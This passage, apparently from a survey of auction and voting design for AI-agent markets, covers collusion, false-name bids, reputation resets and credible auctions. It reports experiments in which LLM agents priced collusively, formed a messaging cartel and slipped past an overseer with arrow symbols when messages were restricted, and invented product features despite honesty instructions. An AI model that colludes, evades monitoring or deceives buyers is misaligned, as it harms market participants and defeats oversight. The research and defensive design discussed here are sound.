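Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two agents with fixed values whose bids settle into a stable pattern. The agents must also be "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose bids that have done badly so far. Minimising regret alone is not enough. Suppose two agents with values of 1 both bid 0, then 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.73, and repeat this cycle, with a coin toss deciding each tie. The average price is 0.46, compared with a competitive price of 1, and each agent gains 0.27 per round. No fixed bid would have earned more against the same rival, so neither agent has any regret. Programmers could build agents that follow this cycle for as long as the other does, and an auditor who checks only for regret would miss the arrangement.

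*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that users can have an incentive to mislead their agents in games other than auctions. In its "meta-game", each user chooses what to tell their agent, and the agents then play the underlying game repeatedly. The meta-game is *manipulation-free* if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to be honest.

In one example, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts its output, and the dishonest firm earns 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to lie, and in equilibrium each declares a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

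### Agreements to bid less

Participants *collude* when they coordinate their behaviour to gain at someone else's expense. In the second-price auction where A, B and C have values of 10, 7 and 4, A would normally pay 7. If B doesn't bid, A pays only 4 and the seller receives 3 less. B loses nothing, because it would have lost the auction anyway, and A and B can split the 3 that A saves.

Whether a mechanism counts as resistant to collusion depends on the definition. Under the weaker definition, a mechanism is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport so that every member gains. The second-price auction meets this definition because only one member of a group can win the item, so the others gain nothing. The stricter definition also rules out lies that help some members and hurt none. The auction fails it because a losing bidder who stays silent can help the winner without hurting itself.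 Top trading cycles, the matching procedure in which participants trade priorities, meets both definitions.

Both versions assume that members can't pay one another. If they can, a group will accept any plan that raises its members' total utility, even one that makes some of them worse off before the payments. AI agents with access to payment systems could make thousands of small payments like these automatically.

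In 2005, Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline studied settings in which each participant's type is a single number, such as its value for an item. They showed that if no group can raise its total utility by misreporting, the mechanism essentially has to offer each participant a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance.

To see why, suppose A's utility rises by g as B's report moves from one value to another, and that the move is divided into many small steps. In a strategyproof mechanism, if B's true value is at the start of a step and it reports the value at the end, it loses at most the size of the step times the resulting change in its chance of winning. That chance moves in only one direction along the path, and by at most 1 in total, so B's losses over all the steps add up to no more than the size of one step. A's gains add up to g. If the steps are smaller than g, A therefore gains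 more than B loses on at least one of them, and the pair profits if B lies. The mechanism can prevent this only if B's report has no effect on A's utility.

For a single item, the operator has to choose one participant and set a price before seeing any bids. Even a fallback offer can make collusion profitable. Suppose the operator offers the item to B for 6 and, if B refuses, to A for 6. B would gain 1 by buying, but A would gain 4 if B refused, so the pair gains 3 more if B refuses and A compensates B. Posted prices are less restrictive when supply is plentiful, as with software licences, because the operator can make everybody the same offer. Goldberg and Hartline also found auctions that resist small groups with high probability instead of with certainty, which gives the designer more options.

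A mechanism that isn't collusion-proof may still make collusion hard to sustain. In the second-price auction, B has no reason to break its promise, because it still can't win at a profit. Under first-price rules, A profits from the deal only if it lowers its bid to just above 4. B could then bid slightly more and gain nearly 3. The two would need a way to enforce the deal, such as future business or a binding contract written in code.

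In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) calculated how patient two bidders must be to take turns winning at a low price. In a first-price auction with finely spaced bids, each must value profit in the next round at least 62% as much as profit in the current one. In a second-price auction, they need almost no patience. By this reasoning, a designer who fears collusion should prefer first-price auctions.

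### Low bids without an agreement

The same paper reports simulations that point the other way. Two agents, each with a value of 1, competed in a million auctions, and the authors repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The agents could bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run value of each bid b. After bidding b, an agent updates only that estimate:

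new Q(b) = 0.95 × old Q(b) + 0.05 × (profit this round + 0.99 × the highest current estimate)

Each agent usually made the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. The agents kept no record of past rounds apart from these estimates, so they couldn't plan punishments or take turns.

In second-price auctions the agents ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive bid. In first-price auctions the seller's average revenue was only 0.24. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one agent tries a new bid. Suppose both agents bid 0.3 in a first-price auction and one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other starts losing, tries different bids and eventually also settles on 0.35. Each now wins half the auctions, as before, but at a higher price. Their estimates of the payoff from bidding 0.35 fall, while their estimates for 0.3 still reflect the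 time when both were bidding 0.3. With some luck, both return to bidding 0.3.

In a second-price auction, a winner has no incentive to lower its bid, because a lower bid doesn't reduce the price it pays. When the agents started at 0.4, their bids climbed back to the competitive level under second-price rules but not under first-price rules. The existence of a dominant strategy doesn't explain the difference. If the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, with nearly all the weight on the lower one, no strategy is dominant, yet the agents still bid competitively.

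Bids rose to about 0.9 when the operator revealed the winning bid after each first-price auction. An agent could then calculate what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After both agents moved to 0.35, each could calculate that 0.3 would now lose, so neither had a reason to return to it. Google introduced this kind of feedback in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules.

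These results seem to contradict Kolumbus and Nisan, who found competitive prices in first-price auctions and low ones in second-price auctions. Two differences in set-up probably explain this. First, Kolumbus and Nisan's agents always know what every bid would have earned, and both studies find competitive prices in first-price auctions when agents have that feedback. Second, Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders have unequal values, so in the second-price auction the loser can never profit and stops learning. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders both have a value of 1, so a losing agent can always earn something by bidding 0.95.

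Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, doubt that such collusion is common in practice. They reproduced the low first-price bids, but the result was not robust to changes in the Q-learning settings. When Q-learning agents faced other popular algorithms, collusion did not appear.

They offer another explanation for why some advertising exchanges lost revenue after adopting first-price auctions. Advertisers often judge their bidding software by return on investment, (value − price) / price, rather than by profit. Take a first-price auction like Alice and Bob's, with a minimum bid of 0.05. In the equilibrium that Bichler and colleagues derive, a bidder with a value of 1 still bids about half of it to maximise profit, but only about a quarter to maximise return on investment. In the second-price auction, truthful bidding remains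 best under either goal. Low first-price bids can therefore come from ordinary competition between agents that maximise return on investment.

### Language models that set prices and bids

Q-learning needs many thousands of rounds of training, which limits its use in real markets, but language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

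The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first included an instruction not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47, and the first brought total profits close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. Even with the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69, compared with the 1.92 that would maximise the firms' joint profit.

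One reason may be the agents' concern about starting a price war, which appeared in some of their notes, especially under the first prompt. To test whether such notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, and more strongly under the first prompt.

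In February 2026 the authors repeated the first-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Over 21 runs, this much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level, at 1.79 on average. Average profits were 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

Fish and colleagues also ran first-price auctions between two GPT-4 bidders with equal values, with 12 runs for each of two prompts. The bidders together kept about 23% of the item's value when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and about 1% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. In both cases the operator told the agents after each round what bid would have been enough to win. The same information made Q-learning agents compete, but it didn't prevent low bids here.

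Agents that can talk to one another have more ways to coordinate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post a price for one lot, and the operator matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the basic set-up, GPT-4.1 sellers could also message one another. Some sessions added an overseer that read the messages and could restrict them, or a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins.

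| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

With messaging, sellers asked for higher prices, their asks grew more alike, and their private plans showed more intent to coordinate. But they didn't earn more. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messaging and 79 without it. They had formed a cartel whose high prices lost it many sales. The uncertainty ranges with and without messaging overlap for both prices and profits, so the cost of colluding is uncertain.

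Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between cost and value, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market. So an average trade price slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion, and the sellers' plans and messages are stronger evidence. Fish and colleagues cite another experiment, published by Andon Labs in 2026, in which language models colluded by communicating through means other than prices.

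### Why definitions based on coalitions miss this

Group strategyproofness and its stricter variants all concern whether a group that starts from truthful reports can gain by changing those reports together. That criterion fits A and B's deal, which has identifiable members and a joint plan. The Q-learning agents had neither; each adjusted its own bid in response to its own results.

These definitions also cover a single round, but a low bid today may pay off only through its effect on a rival's later bids. Even posted prices can fail this way. If the operator lowers its price whenever sales are slow, buyers' agents may learn to delay buying until it does. First-price auctions and pricing contests also have no truthful report to use as a baseline, because every sensible bid or price is already strategic.

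Competition law has a similar gap where it requires proof of an agreement. A merchant may not intend to collude, and may not know that its software has learned to keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no. Regulators may not accept ignorance as an excuse, though. "'The model did it' is not compliance," a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement said in May 2026.

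### How well the remedies work

Designers have borrowed many of their ideas for preventing collusion from human markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys these ideas, including the common advice to use sealed bids, because bidders in an open ascending auction can signal to one another and quickly punish anyone who breaks a deal. That advice conflicts with the case for ascending clock auctions, which help language models see that truthful bidding is safe. A designer can reduce the conflict by hiding when rivals drop out, as Zhu and colleagues did in their clock auctions.

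Whether first-price or second-price rules are better depends on the kind of collusion. First-price rules make an explicit deal harder to keep, because the bidder who agreed to lose can profit by breaking it. Second-price rules worked better against Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents, which made no deals. A designer who doesn't know what software the bidders use can't choose a format that is safe against both kinds of collusion.

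Giving bidders feedback poses a similar problem. Revealing the winning bid made simple Q-learning agents compete, but Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory of past bids could use the same information to monitor one another. Regulators of human markets often restrict information for this reason. For example, after container shipping companies publicly announced future price rises, the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

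Adding competitors can reduce collusion, within limits. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, a third Q-learning bidder made low first-price bids less likely, but the low bids returned when the agents gave more weight to future profits. When an outside bidder instead bid at random between 0 and 1, the two learning agents mostly bid 0.6 or 0.65, although 0.5 would have been best for them jointly. A minimum price of 0.2 ruled out the lowest bids but left the agents' bids well below the competitive level. Idowu and colleagues give an example from a human market, in which the arrival of a fourth mobile operator in France in 2012 pushed the three incumbents into launching low-cost brands. However, counting accounts can overstate the number of competitors, because one user may control several.

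Mixing different models or algorithms reduces collusion less reliably among language models than among Q-learning agents. Bichler and colleagues found no collusion when different algorithms competed. When Fish and colleagues paired GPT-4 agents with different prompts, both still priced above the competitive level, although the agent with the reminder about undercutting set lower prices and earned more. In the metals market, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture. The mixed group had the highest total profit, though the ranges again overlap. Fish and colleagues later found that Claude and Gemini models also tend towards high prices, to varying degrees.

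Operators can also penalise agents that appear to collude. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which a penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion between Q-learning agents. Outside a simulation, a developer could escape a ban or a bad reputation by relaunching a slightly altered agent under a new name. An operator would also have to distinguish harmful coordination from useful coordination.

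Other pressures can defeat monitoring. In the metals market, the overseer by itself reduced coordination and prices, but it made almost no difference to prices once the chief executive's threat was added. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers continued with symbols such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest a price cut. An overseer that reads messages would also have found nothing in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, where the agents sent no messages.

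Changing the agents' instructions is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory makes collusion harder to sustain because agents care less about future retaliation. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than without the instruction. Users usually write these prompts, and sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to choose wording that lowers them.

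## One participant under many names

Separate users who collude have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep to it. A user who takes part under several names avoids all of this, because one person receives all the gains. Computer scientists use the term *Sybil attack*, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur, for subverting a system with many fake identities. Economists speak of *false-name bids* in auctions and *false-name votes* in elections.

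In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) adapted the standard model to cover participants with several identities. Each participant controls a set of identities that the operator cannot link to one another. It can send a report under any of them, keeps everything they win and makes all their payments. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if, whatever the others do, a participant does best by reporting its true type under just one identity. Since the participant's options include lying under a single identity and staying out, a false-name-proof mechanism is strategyproof and individually rational. The model assumes that participants cannot impersonate one another.

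### Two names in a VCG auction

Suppose an operator sells two items in a VCG auction. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and either item alone at 0. Bidder 2 values each item at 4, so the pair is worth 8 to it. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins the pair, pays 8 and gains 2, while bidder 2 gets nothing.

Bidder 2 can instead open two accounts, 2a and 2b, and use each to bid 10 for a different item. Bidder 2 then wins both items for free, as in the earlier case of two accounts with one owner.

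| Name | Bid | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 10 for the first item | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2b | 10 for the second item | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bidder 1 | 10 for the pair | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Without 2a, the others' best total would still be 10, because 2b's bid for one item matches bidder 1's bid for the pair. So 2a appears to harm nobody and pays nothing. The same is true of 2b, even though together they outbid bidder 1. Bidder 2 gains 8, the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

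The trick needs large bids. If each account bids x, with x between 5 and 10, each pays 10 − x, so bidder 2 profits only if x is above 6. But large bids are risky. If a third bidder values the first item at 9, account 2a pays 9 and bidder 2 loses 1 overall. It would have gained 3 by bidding honestly under one name. An AI agent that can predict its rivals' bids faces less risk.

Splitting a bid between two names can save a bidder money even if neither bid exaggerates an item's value. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12 but places no value on either item alone. Under one name, the first bidder wins both items for 12. If it instead bids 7 for one item under each of two names, it wins both for 5 each, or 10 in total.

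*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a variant in which the user abandons one of the names. One rival bids 100 for a pair of items and another bids 40 for the first item alone. A third bidder wants only the second item, which it values at 20. It bids 100 for the first item under one name and 60 for the second under another. It wins both items, owing 40 under the first name and nothing under the second. It then ignores messages to the first name, leaving the 40 unpaid, and collects the second item for free. The usual definition of false-name-proofness doesn't cover unpaid bids, but most known false-name-proof mechanisms also resist them.

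Using false names resembles collusion, but a mechanism that prevents one may not prevent the other. Suppose an operator offers one item at a fixed price and picks a winner at random from those willing to pay it. No group gains by misreporting, but a participant with ten names has ten chances to win. Conversely, Yokoo and colleagues describe a case where VCG is false-name-proof, but two bidders can cut their payments from 8 to 0 if each stops bidding on the item the other prefers.

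### How much efficiency a false-name-proof auction gives up

VCG is safe under some conditions. Let V(S) be the most value that a set S of names can get from the items, according to their reports. Take two names a and b, and let Y be everyone else. If one identity submitted the combined bid of a and b, it would save this much compared with the two separate payments:

V(Y with a) + V(Y with b) − V(Y) − V(Y with a and b)

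In the example above, this is 10 + 10 − 10 − 20 = −10, so a single identity would have paid 10 more. VCG is false-name-proof if the expression can never be negative, which means that a newcomer adds less value the more participants are already there. This holds when items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a participant drop another. Identical units are a simple case if each extra unit is worth no more than the last. The condition must also hold for false reports, because one participant's odd report could make false names profitable for another. Conitzer and Yokoo consider the condition of limited use, since designers often sell items together because they are worth more as a set.

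Yokoo and colleagues prove that, without such restrictions, no false-name-proof auction for several items is always efficient. To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose a rival values two items at 12 together and at nothing separately, and two other bidders each want one item and value it at 10.

1. Efficiency requires the two small bidders to win. Each would still win with any bid above 2, so in a strategyproof auction neither can pay more than 2.
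2. Now replace them with one bidder who values each item at 10. It must get the pair for at most 4, or it would split into two names and pay that.
3. The price on a bidder's menu can't depend on its own report. So a bidder who values each item at only 5 can also get the pair for at most 4, by reporting 10 for each.
4. That bidder values the pair at 10 and the rival values it at 12. Either the auction is inefficient or the bidder has a profitable lie.

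*Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the achievable value, which is two thirds for two items and a fifth for nine. In the paper's worst case, one participant bids 10 for everything, another bids just under 10 for the first item, and others bid just under 5 for each remaining item. The auction has to sell everything to the first participant, because otherwise someone who wants a single item could profit by adding a false bid for another. The theorem covers auctions that use no randomness and treat all items alike. It also assumes that a participant who is winning everything would still win everything if the seller added an item that nobody else wanted.

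The simplest false-name-proof auction sells all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. In the example, unless bidder 2 bids more than the bundle is worth to it, bidder 1 wins and pays 8, whatever names bidder 2 uses. Bidding under a second name can only raise the price a bidder pays. But the auction can never divide the items. If m participants each want a different item and value it at just under 10, and another participant values the whole bundle at 10, that participant wins everything and the auction achieves only about 1/m of the possible value.

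Iwasaki and colleagues designed another auction that reaches the 2/(m + 1) limit. It compares the highest bid for the bundle with the highest bids for single items. If the bundle bid is at least twice the second-highest of these, its bidder gets everything. Otherwise, the auction sells the two items with the highest single bids and leaves the rest unsold. Accounts 2a and 2b would still win here, but each would pay 5, half of bidder 1's bid, for a total of 10 on items worth 8. The proof applies only to participants who each want one particular bundle, and the auction never has more than two winners.

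These are worst cases, so an operator might reasonably keep VCG. If items are worth only somewhat more together than apart, VCG still secures a constant fraction of the achievable value even when participants use false names. Researchers have begun training neural networks to find false-name-proof auctions.

### Voting with free identities

Payments limit what a bidder can do with false names in an auction, since the bidder has to pay for whatever those names win. Voting has no such limit. Majority rule between two plans is strategyproof, but one voter facing two opponents can cast two extra votes under false names and win.

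One rule that resists voting under false names is to adopt a plan if all the votes favour it and to toss a coin otherwise. A participant who votes for the same plan again under a second name then changes nothing. However, if 100 voters want one plan and a single voter wants the other, each plan still has an even chance.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, shows that only one kind of voting rule treats all options alike and never rewards casting extra votes or staying away. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

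Such a rule can fail to choose the favourite even when agreement is overwhelming. With three plans that everyone ranks in the same order, the favourite wins at most two thirds of the time, because one draw in three leaves it out. With ten plans, it wins at most a fifth of the time. Strategyproofness alone is less restrictive. For example, it allows an operator to pick a voter at random and adopt that voter's favourite. But when identities are free, a participant can raise their chance of being picked by voting under more names.

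Voting rules that don't use chance are even more limited. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that when voters may hold any strict ranking, no such rule can treat all options alike and also ensure that voters never gain by casting extra votes or abstaining. Giving up equal treatment allows rules such as "keep the current plan unless every vote favours the new one", which gives every voter a veto.

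All this assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption. As a simple example, suppose each extra vote costs 10 cents and every voter values their preferred plan 1 euro more than the alternative. Each of the two plans has a 50% chance of winning if they tie, and each vote of lead adds ten percentage points to the leader's chance, so a plan that leads by five votes is certain to win. An extra vote is then worth at most 10 cents, so nobody gains by buying one. But the operator must know how much the voters have at stake, because someone with 100 euros at stake would buy the votes.

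Free identities also distort the statistics that operators might use to watch a market. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that if users cannot change an inequality measure by splitting their wealth across accounts, the measure can depend only on total wealth, so it cannot distinguish one rich owner from many equal owners with the same total wealth. Splitting can make a market look less equal as well as more equal. If one of two users with 10 each splits their money into accounts of 9 and 1, the standard Gini coefficient rises.

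### Sellers that can start again

Many online markets rely on ratings instead of verified identities. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as merchants invented product features in 63–80% of listings when competing for sales, despite being instructed to be honest. A rating penalty based on customer complaints, combined with a prompt to reflect whenever the rating fell, greatly reduced the fabrication. But in the paper's model, each merchant keeps one rating record throughout, so it cannot escape the penalty by opening a new account.

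In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market where one participant can sell under many names. Twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest user controlled up to nine of the sellers, which advertised cars as being in better condition than they were and wrote in different styles to hide that they were connected. A seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the user replaced the account with a new one whose rating started at 0.8.

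When there were three fake sellers, they received less than 5% of revenue. When there were nine, they made up three-quarters of the sellers but received only 10–17% of revenue, depending on the buyers' model, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. Much of the damage came from reduced trade, as bids dropped from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and fake ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers didn't use this gap consistently.

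Telling buyers to check prices and ratings against the descriptions cut the fake sellers' revenue share by about 30% when there were six of them. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to resist the fraud. It detected 92% of fake listings, up from 88% before training, and bought 11% of them, but it also bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time. The experiments used three runs per setting and a fixed starting rating, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real markets. An operator could make resets less attractive by starting new accounts at a lower rating, but this would disadvantage honest newcomers equally.

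Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse when a rating is enough to keep an AI agent honest. In their model, customers entrust more business to an agent with a better rating and a longer record. At any point, the agent can cheat once, keep part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. It cheats if

gain from cheating > (value of carrying on − value of starting again) + cost of the reset

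Suppose an agent earns 10 a week and could take 100 by cheating, but would then have to spend 5 on a new account and wait eight weeks for business to return. Cheating would cost it 85, leaving a net gain of 15. If the agent's reputation grows and its business doubles, cheating brings 200 and costs 165, so the net gain rises to 35. A deposit that the agent forfeits when caught can make cheating cost more than it brings. However, Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest business more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

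### Paying contributors without knowing who they are

Ratings are meant to attach a history to a name. Payments can sometimes work without that history. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) shows this for open contests in which people and AI agents improve a shared solution, for example by making a program faster. The organisers publish each accepted improvement, and the next contributor builds on it.

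When prizes depend on rank, a participant can gain by entering under several names. In an example from Zanolini and Le, Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and then Alice raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. If the contest pays $600 for the largest step and $400 to the second-largest contributor, Alice can submit her steps under two names and take Carol's prize as well. They also replayed part of a real contest with $20,000 in prizes and found that one winner could have collected $9,600 this way instead of $6,000.

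The alternative is to pay for progress. The organisers fix a price curve Φ in advance and pay Φ(b) − Φ(a) for raising the score from a to b. If someone splits the step at c, the two payments are Φ(c) − Φ(a) and Φ(b) − Φ(c), which add up to the same amount. At $100 a point, Alice earns $1,000 and Carol $400, whatever names they use. Someone who copies Alice's work and adds 0.01 earns $1.

This works if the score is exact. With a noisy score, a useless change sometimes passes by luck, and Zanolini and Le saw a test accept a renamed variable in 8 of 20 attempts. They prove that, with independent and normally distributed noise, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something for useless changes on average. A fee for each submission can remove the profit from trying repeatedly, and the organisers still don't need to know who is behind the submissions. But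 they need honest testers and a reliable limit on the noise. The prize fund also ran out in 35–42% of the simulated contests.

Rewarding people whose earlier work helped others is harder. If contributors can name those they built on, they can also name a second account of their own. Zanolini and Le show that when such an account can't be distinguished from a real earlier contributor, the rule can pay no more for this credit than a lie would cost.

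### Making identities costly

The other approach is to limit how many names a user can have. Conitzer and Yokoo review the methods available in 2010, such as limits on accounts per internet address and puzzles that only humans can solve. The puzzles are no use in a market for AI agents because they are meant to exclude software. Conitzer and Yokoo warn that the methods they review may prevent thousands of fake accounts but not a handful, and two are enough in the VCG example.

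A fee per name works only if honest participants gain more from taking part than a cheat gains from each extra name. In the VCG example, a fee of 4 per name would cancel bidder 2's gain of 8, but bidder 1 gains only 2 by taking part honestly, so it would stay away. A refundable deposit costs honest participants less, but it deters only cheating that the operator can detect and prove, and the bids from 2a and 2b look like those of two ordinary bidders.

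*Attestation* uses cryptographic evidence to show which software is running and where. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can establish that an instance is unique. Existing systems can issue separate certificates to thousands of copies of the same agent. These certificates distinguish the copies but don't show whether they serve the same user, which an auction operator needs to know. Even with a hardware link, a user can have as many identities as the machines they can buy or rent.

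Tying each AI agent to a person or company addresses that question directly. It assumes somebody checks the link and that users can't create legal persons cheaply, although shell companies already let people spread their wealth across several names. The infrastructure is also incomplete. According to Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give AI agents their own identities, and most of the others let them use shared keys or an employee's credentials. The common authorisation standard, OAuth 2.0, can show that a user authorised an agent, but not that the agent then passed the task to a second agent, which passed it to a third. Blockchain developers are writing standards for registering agents, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists only 2 of 13 AI-specific Ethereum standards as final.

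A false-name-proof mechanism does not require identity verification, so users can remain anonymous. But it loses efficiency even when nobody cheats, and it does not stop separate users from colluding. Verified identities would let the operator keep VCG or majority voting, as long as verification rarely fails.

Conitzer and Yokoo see most promise in combining the two approaches. One way is to check identities only where they could matter. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes that the operator first collect the reports, then test whether particular groups of them come from different participants, and discard some if they do not. In the two-item auction, the operator could ask 2a and 2b to prove they belong to different users before handing over the items, and leave bidder 1 anonymous.

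## Dishonest operators and binding commitments in code

Even a perfect check on bidders' identities does not protect against an operator that invents bids. The guarantees so far rest on the assumptions that the operator follows its own rules and that no bidder can commit in advance to a response that depends on what the others do. Neither assumption is safe when software runs the auction and other software bids in it.

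### Inventing the second-highest bid

In the second-price auction where A, B and C have values of 10, 7 and 4, the operator can earn an extra 2.99 from A by inventing a bid of 9.99. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

A departure from the rules is *safe* if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is *credible* if no safe departure earns the operator more on average than following the rules. The definition assumes the operator talks to each bidder privately. If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the problem would disappear.

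Akbarpour and Li then prove a trilemma for auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders' values drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Such an auction can have any two of the properties below but not all three, and each pair uniquely determines a familiar format.

| Auction, with the best minimum price | Static (one sealed bid each) | Strategyproof | Credible |
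|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending clock | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and would notice any other charge. A static strategyproof auction has to base the winner's price on the other bids, which the operator has seen but the winner has not, so the winner may not notice an incorrect charge.

The clock auction is credible because the operator never learns how much more A would pay. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so the best minimum price is 5. B leaves at 7, and the operator can sell to A for 7. If the operator instead pretends that someone else is still bidding until the price reaches 8, A stays with probability 2/3, and expected revenue falls to 5.33.

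However, a clock auction can take many rounds, and some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) also show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows its cost for the item, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, while the ascending auction can remain credible.

### Sealing bids with cryptography

Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, get around the trilemma by assuming that the operator cannot break standard cryptography. Their *deferred revelation auction* has four steps:

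1. Each bidder combines its bid with a random number to compute a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the bid from it, and the bidder cannot later open it to show a different bid.
2. The operator forwards every commitment to every bidder.
3. The bidders reveal their bids and random numbers. The operator forwards these too, so that everyone can check them against the commitments.
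4. The highest revealed bid wins and pays the second-highest, or the minimum price if that is higher. Anyone who failed to reveal a bid pays a fine to the winner, which a deposit can secure.

Without the fine, the operator could commit to fake bids and reveal only those that raise its revenue. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An honest operator earns 1. A dishonest operator commits to a fake bid of 2. If the real bid is 2, the operator reveals the fake bid and charges 2, with the tie going to the real bidder. If the real bid is 1, the operator hides the fake bid and charges 1. Its average revenue is 1.5. With a fine of 1 for hiding the fake bid, the operator nets 0 when the real bid is 1, so its average revenue falls to 1, the same as an honest operator's.

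The size of the fine depends on how likely very high values are. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) the corresponding density. The *virtual value*

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

measures the revenue a seller can expect from a bidder of type v, after allowing for the lower prices that other types must then get. With values spread evenly between 0 and 10, φ(v) = 2v − 10, which is zero at the best minimum price, 5. If φ rises at least as fast as v, as it does here, Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, show that no smaller amount works for this whole class of distributions.

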